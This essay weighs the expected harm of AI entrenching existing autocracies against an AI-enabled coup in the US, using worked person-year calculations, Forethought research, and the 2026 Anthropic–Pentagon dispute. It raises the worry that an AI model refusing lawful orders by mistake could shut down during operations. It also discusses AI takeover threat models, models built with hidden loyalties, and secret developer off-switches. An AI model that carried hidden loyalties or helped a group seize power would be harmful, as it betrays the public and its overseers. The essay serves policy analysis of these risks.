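The V-Dem Institute's 2026 report (Nord et al.) estimates that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies, up from 72% in the 2025 edition (cited by Democracy Without Borders). A world dictatorship would rule about 8.2 billion people, only 1.4 times as many. If AI entrenched every existing autocracy at once, headcount alone would give little reason to think world rule much worse. The gap is wider if AI entrenched a single autocracy, since world rule would cover about six times as many people as live in China and about 900 times as many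 as live in Belarus.

The ratio of 1.4 depends heavily on India. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people make up most of that fall. If India counted as a democracy, autocracies would hold about 4.6 billion people and the ratio would be 1.8. Nord and colleagues also consider Indonesia and Mexico, which together have roughly 400 million people, too close to the boundary to classify with confidence. If all three countries counted as democracies, world rule would affect about twice as many people as live in autocracies now.

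Entrenchment would also harm some of these people more than others. About 2.3 billion live in closed autocracies such as China, where citizens already have no real vote. The other 3.8 billion live in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair. Countries like these sometimes recover, and Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. If AI made the government impossible to remove, someone in India or Turkey would lose a realistic chance of change, which is a larger loss than someone in North Korea would suffer.

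### A worked example

Nobody has reliable estimates of the other quantities, so the inputs below are invented to show how the calculation behaves. In the example, the Chinese Communist Party has a 90% chance of using AI to entrench itself for 50 years. A small group has a 5% chance of seizing power in the United States. If it succeeds, it has a 30% chance of going on to rule the whole world for 500 years. Otherwise it rules only the US, for 50 years.

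| Outcome | Probability | People | Years | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment in China | 0.9 | 1.4 billion | 50 | 63 billion |
| US seizure that goes global | 0.05 × 0.3 | 8.2 billion | 500 | 61.5 billion |
| US seizure that stays national | 0.05 × 0.7 | 0.34 billion | 50 | 0.6 billion |

The two US rows add up to about 62 billion, almost the same as the Chinese total, because a US seizure of power is 18 times less likely than Chinese entrenchment but about 18 times worse on average if it happens (1,242 billion person-years against 70 billion). Nearly all of the expected harm from a US seizure comes from the 1.5% chance of a world dictatorship. A coup that stayed inside the US would add less than 1% as much expected harm as entrenchment in China.

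The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | China (billion person-years) | US seizure (billion person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 62 |
| Chance of entrenchment in China is 50% | 35 | 62 |
| Chance of a US seizure is 2% | 63 | 25 |
| Chance of a US seizure is 10% | 63 | 124 |
| Chance of going global is 10% | 63 | 21 |
| Chance of going global is 60% | 63 | 123 |
| World regime lasts 50 years | 63 | 7 |
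| World regime lasts 5,000 years | 63 | 616 |
| Chinese regime lasts 500 years | 630 | 62 |

Doubling any of these inputs roughly doubles the total it belongs to, so the inputs people know least about decide the result. The world's population is known to within a few per cent, and the chance of entrenchment in China can't rise much above 90%. But a world regime might last 20 years or 20,000, and reasonable people could put the chance of a coup going global anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

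With the other inputs fixed, a US seizure comes out worse only if the resulting world regime lasts more than about ten times as long as the Chinese one. In the simple model of regime collapse, where AI removes 99% of the danger from insiders, a national regime lasts about 340 years and a world regime about 2,100, which is only six times as long. With those durations, entrenchment in China comes to about 430 billion person-years and the US seizure to about 260 billion. If China also had a nuclear deterrent that kept its regime safe for 2,000 years, entrenchment there would be about nine times as bad in expectation as the seizure. A seizure is therefore worse only if the world dictatorship is long-lived and either the national one is fairly short-lived or a seizure is much more likely than 5%.

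Counting only the harm that AI adds moves the result the other way. If the Chinese Communist Party would have kept power for 25 of the 50 years without AI, its total falls by half, to about 32 billion person-years. The US total hardly changes, because a coup without AI would be unlikely to reach beyond the country. Many people under a world dictatorship would have lived under their own dictators for a while anyway, but 25 years is a small part of 500. After both adjustments, the US total is about 60 billion, almost twice the Chinese total.

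The example leaves out two considerations that favour the opposite conclusion. First, it assumes that an entrenched China never dominates other countries. If there were a 2% chance that the party went on to rule the world for 500 years, China's total would rise from 63 billion to about 136 billion person-years. Second, it compares the US with only one autocracy, though AI could help dozens entrench themselves. If every current autocracy had a 90% chance of being entrenched for 50 years, the total would be 270 billion person-years. The world regime would have to last about 2,200 years to match that.

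The example treats a year of dictatorship in the twenty-fifth century as equal to one now. Most of the people a 500-year regime would harm have not been born, so someone who gave weight only to people alive today would count few years beyond the first 50 or so, and would put the US total at about 7 billion person-years. Davidson and others at Forethought care a great deal about the long-term future, which partly explains why a small chance of permanent world rule worries them so much.

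The inputs are also connected. A fast, concentrated intelligence explosion would make a coup easier and, Forethought argues, would also make the leading project more likely to decide what happens to the world. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of such an explosion within five years at around 50%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that with an explosion a coup has a 9% chance of happening and goes global half the time, and that without one it has a 1% chance and goes global 2% of the time. The overall chance of a coup is still 5%, and the chance that control of the US brings control of the world averages 26% across the two futures. But nearly all the coups happen after an explosion, so 45% of them go global, which raises the expected harm from about 54 billion to 93 billion person-years.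 Estimating the two chances separately and multiplying them therefore understates the expected harm of a seizure.

### Who would rule

All these totals set B at 1, which assumes that a year under one dictator is as bad as a year under any other. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson notes that people differ enormously in how kind they are, and he thinks those willing to seize power over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a ruler might be cruel out of sadism or revenge, which would make the outcome far worse than neglect would.

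Davidson also argues that people with these traits often harm others because it helps them get ahead. A ruler who already controlled the world, with advanced technology and abundant resources, would have less to gain from mistreating anyone and might behave better once secure. This argument fits rulers who repress out of fear, but it fits less well with the totalitarian regimes Caplan studied, which used far more terror than they needed to stay in power.

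Davidson wrote the essay to compare a human takeover with a takeover by AI systems pursuing their own goals, and he leaned towards thinking the human one would be worse. His point about selection applies to coups in general, but it gives little basis for comparing usurpers with rulers who inherited a dictatorship. Officials in the Chinese Communist Party also reach the top by defeating rivals over decades in a system that punishes scruples.

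The kind of person who seizes power might also be different if AI did most of the work. A commenter on an online forum, replying to a similar argument, accepts that past dictators have tended to be ruthless, but suggests that taking over with AI would require less political manoeuvring and desire to dominate people, and more technical understanding and foresight. The commenter does not think it is clear that such a person would have worse values than the average human, which the commenter considers a low standard. The few people in a position to attempt an AI-enabled coup would be presidents, generals and the heads of AI projects, so a great deal would depend on who held those posts at the time.

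In the same reply, the writer questions two other reasons for thinking coups especially bad. The first is that people make moral progress partly by arguing in public, which a dictatorship would stop. The writer expects AI-written persuasion to wreck public debate even if nobody seizes power, and thinks a wise dictator could use AI to create better ways of making moral progress. The second is that groups with different values can trade so that each gets more of what it cares about, and a sole ruler would have nobody to trade with. The writer worries that competition might derail the philosophical thinking on which even larger gains depend.

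These doubts are about whether a coup is worse than a competitive world full of powerful AI. They give no reason to prefer an entrenched autocracy, which would also suppress public debate. At most, they make a seizure of power look less bad in absolute terms. They also depend on the hope that the dictator would be wise, and the reply gives no reason to expect someone better than an average person.

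Whether one person or a group takes power may matter more. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that ten rulers would be better than one and a hundred better than ten, though all would be very bad. A group holds more moral views, its members have to compromise, and the process that selects them favours psychopaths a little less. By this reasoning, a ruling party with a functioning leadership is preferable to a lone usurper.

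China's history suggests that the number of people who actually share power matters more than whether a party exists. Under Mao, the Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The same party ruled after his death, but its leaders shared power more and abandoned his most destructive policies. However, AI could reduce the number of people sharing power in Beijing too, and an entrenched party might turn into one-man rule without a visible coup.

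Davidson also considers competence. He expects that the head of an AI laboratory would be a more competent dictator than a head of state, though he thinks dogmatic people in either job would ignore good advice. A ruler could program AI advisers to agree with him, which might leave him worse informed than human ministers would. Greater competence could help a regime avoid famines and accidental wars, but it could also help the regime stay in power, so a competent dictator might lower B while raising T.

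The Chinese Communist Party's record is known. Most Chinese citizens live ordinary lives, while the state has detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Nobody knows how a usurper in Washington would rule. In an expected-harm calculation, a small chance of extreme cruelty can outweigh a large chance of ordinary repression. If nine out of ten possible usurpers ruled about as harshly as the party does and the tenth ruled ten times as harshly, the average B would be 1.9, and the seizure's total in the worked example would rise from 62 billion to about 118 billion.

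### How often rich democracies fall

Coups and complete breakdowns are very rare in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Between 1950 and 1990, democracies above that income level had existed for a combined total of more than 700 years. Even with no collapses in that time, the yearly risk could be as high as about 0.4%, or roughly a 12% chance of collapse over 30 years. The true risk is probably a good deal lower, but the record is too short to prove it.

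The record has also been broken. Nord and colleagues classify Hungary, a member of the EU, as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and it is much richer than Argentina was in 1975. Hungary's elected government weakened the courts and the press over more than a decade, without the army's help. Every country in Western Europe and North America is still a democracy on the same measure.

South Korea came close to a more sudden breakdown. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed fences to get in and voted 190 to 0 to lift it, while many of the soldiers held back from using force. Yoon complied within hours. The case supports the usual optimism about rich democracies, but it also shows that this optimism depends heavily on soldiers hesitating. Automated troops under the president's control might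 have kept the legislators out.

That is why the historical rate is a poor guide to the danger from AI. In the podcast interview, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the US over the next 30 years was about 10%. If AI had no effect and existing political trends continued, he would put the chance of losing democracy at around 2%, or about one collapse per 1,500 years of democracy, which is well within what the historical record allows. He adds the other eight points because he expects very fast AI progress, almost no regulation of AI companies, and a president whom other institutions struggle to restrain. If the worked example uses 10%, a US seizure has about twice the expected harm of entrenchment in China.

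The ten per cent figure is a guess by one researcher, Davidson, who works on this risk for a living and added "or something" to it. He expects the danger to appear and be settled one way or the other within about four years, perhaps without an election in between, rather than stay the same every year. If governments and armies had by then adopted AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious orders, democracies could become safer from coups than they are now. An estimate for 30 years therefore depends mostly on how those few years go.

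The likelihood of entrenchment is also less certain than the 90% in the example might suggest, because dictatorships sometimes fall unexpectedly and the AI might not work as intended.

### The dispute over Claude's military uses

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested some of the checks that would have to stop an AI-enabled coup. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, both of which someone trying to seize power would want.

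After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk under two laws (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours (Associated Press, *Judge*, 2026).

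The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views. She found no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, and blocked the agency ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

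On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

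Nobody accused the government of planning a coup, and it said it wanted only lawful uses, but the quarrel still shows what happens when one company refuses. Anthropic refused and survived, and a judge protected its right to criticise the government. But the military didn't lose access to AI, because a competitor took the work almost at once. Competition among developers makes a corporate coup harder, but it also makes it easier for the state to replace a company that objects.

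The courts had still not decided the appeal in late November, about nine months after the dispute began, although Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures much earlier. If AI compressed years of military change into months, the systems at issue in a similar case could be obsolete before the case ended.

The appeals court's worry also points to a difficulty with safeguards built into AI. A model that can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a legal one by mistake, and a commander in battle has good reason to fear that. Government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't inspect them the way it inspects hardware. Davidson says that it is "not really legitimate" for private companies to constrain an elected government. He suggests that companies instead justify monitoring powerful systems by the risk that they might malfunction, since the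 same monitoring would reveal anyone giving them illegal instructions. A government that had set out to use AI illegally would presumably refuse the monitoring too.

### Remedies that reduce one risk and raise another

Many proposals for keeping China from dominating AI would concentrate power in the US. The clearest example is a single national AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The paper also cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models.

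*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2024) examines the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. Combining all the West's computing power could widen the American lead, which might let the US slow down later to make its systems safe. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might be politically unable to pause because it had been justified to the public as a race against China. The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer places to attack and more money for defence, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might try harder and sooner to break in.

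The effect on power is clearer. Rival laboratories now have the expertise to notice if one of them builds hidden loyalties into its models, and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives many people access to powerful AI. A merged project would remove both protections and work more closely with the White House. The government could let many companies sell services based on its models, or limit its legal powers. Davidson and Hadshar think these measures would be weaker than competition because officials could reverse them. They tentatively conclude that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but say nobody should be confident either way.

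Davidson and Hadshar ask whether it would be better for the US to be more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Using the invented figures from the worked example, each extra percentage point of risk of a US seizure adds about 12 billion person-years of expected harm, and each point taken off the chance of Chinese world rule removes about 40 billion. If a merger raised the risk of a seizure from 5% to 8%, it would have to cut the chance of Chinese world rule by only about one percentage point to offset the added harm. A person who believed the merger would hold China back could therefore support it while fearing a coup. But Davidson and Hadshar don't expect it to make an American victory significantly more likely, and if they are right, the merger isn't worth the extra risk.

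Export controls on chips involve a similar trade-off, because they widen the American lead that a usurper would inherit. Suppose stricter controls cut the chance of China ruling the world by one percentage point but raised the chance that a US seizure went global from 30% to 40%. If the risk of a US seizure is 5%, the controls prevent about 40 billion person-years of expected harm and add about 20 billion. If the risk is 10%, as Davidson guesses, the two effects cancel out. Export controls are easier to defend than a merger because they leave several American laboratories competing, so they don't make a coup easier to carry out.

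Other remedies shift risk between companies and the state. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup but could also weaken it as a check on the government. A well-meaning developer might want a secret way to switch off its systems if officials tried to seize power with them, and an audit would find it. Closer government oversight of laboratories restrains their directors but gives more power to officials who might abuse it. AI tools that help citizens organise could also help people plan a coup.

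Some measures avoid most of this conflict. AI systems that obeyed the law rather than any one person would make both presidential and corporate coups harder without necessarily slowing American progress. Davidson told Gultasli that democracies should also use AI to advise officials and negotiate agreements quickly, because handing all decisions to one trusted leader would be extremely dangerous.

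He also wants governments to prepare an agreement with China to slow or pause AI development, though he doesn't think it should be used yet. Because China is behind, he thinks it might accept in return for a larger role in governing powerful AI. If the deal held, it would reduce the chance that either country dominated the world. It would not loosen the party's control within China, and Beijing would be unlikely to sign a deal that did.
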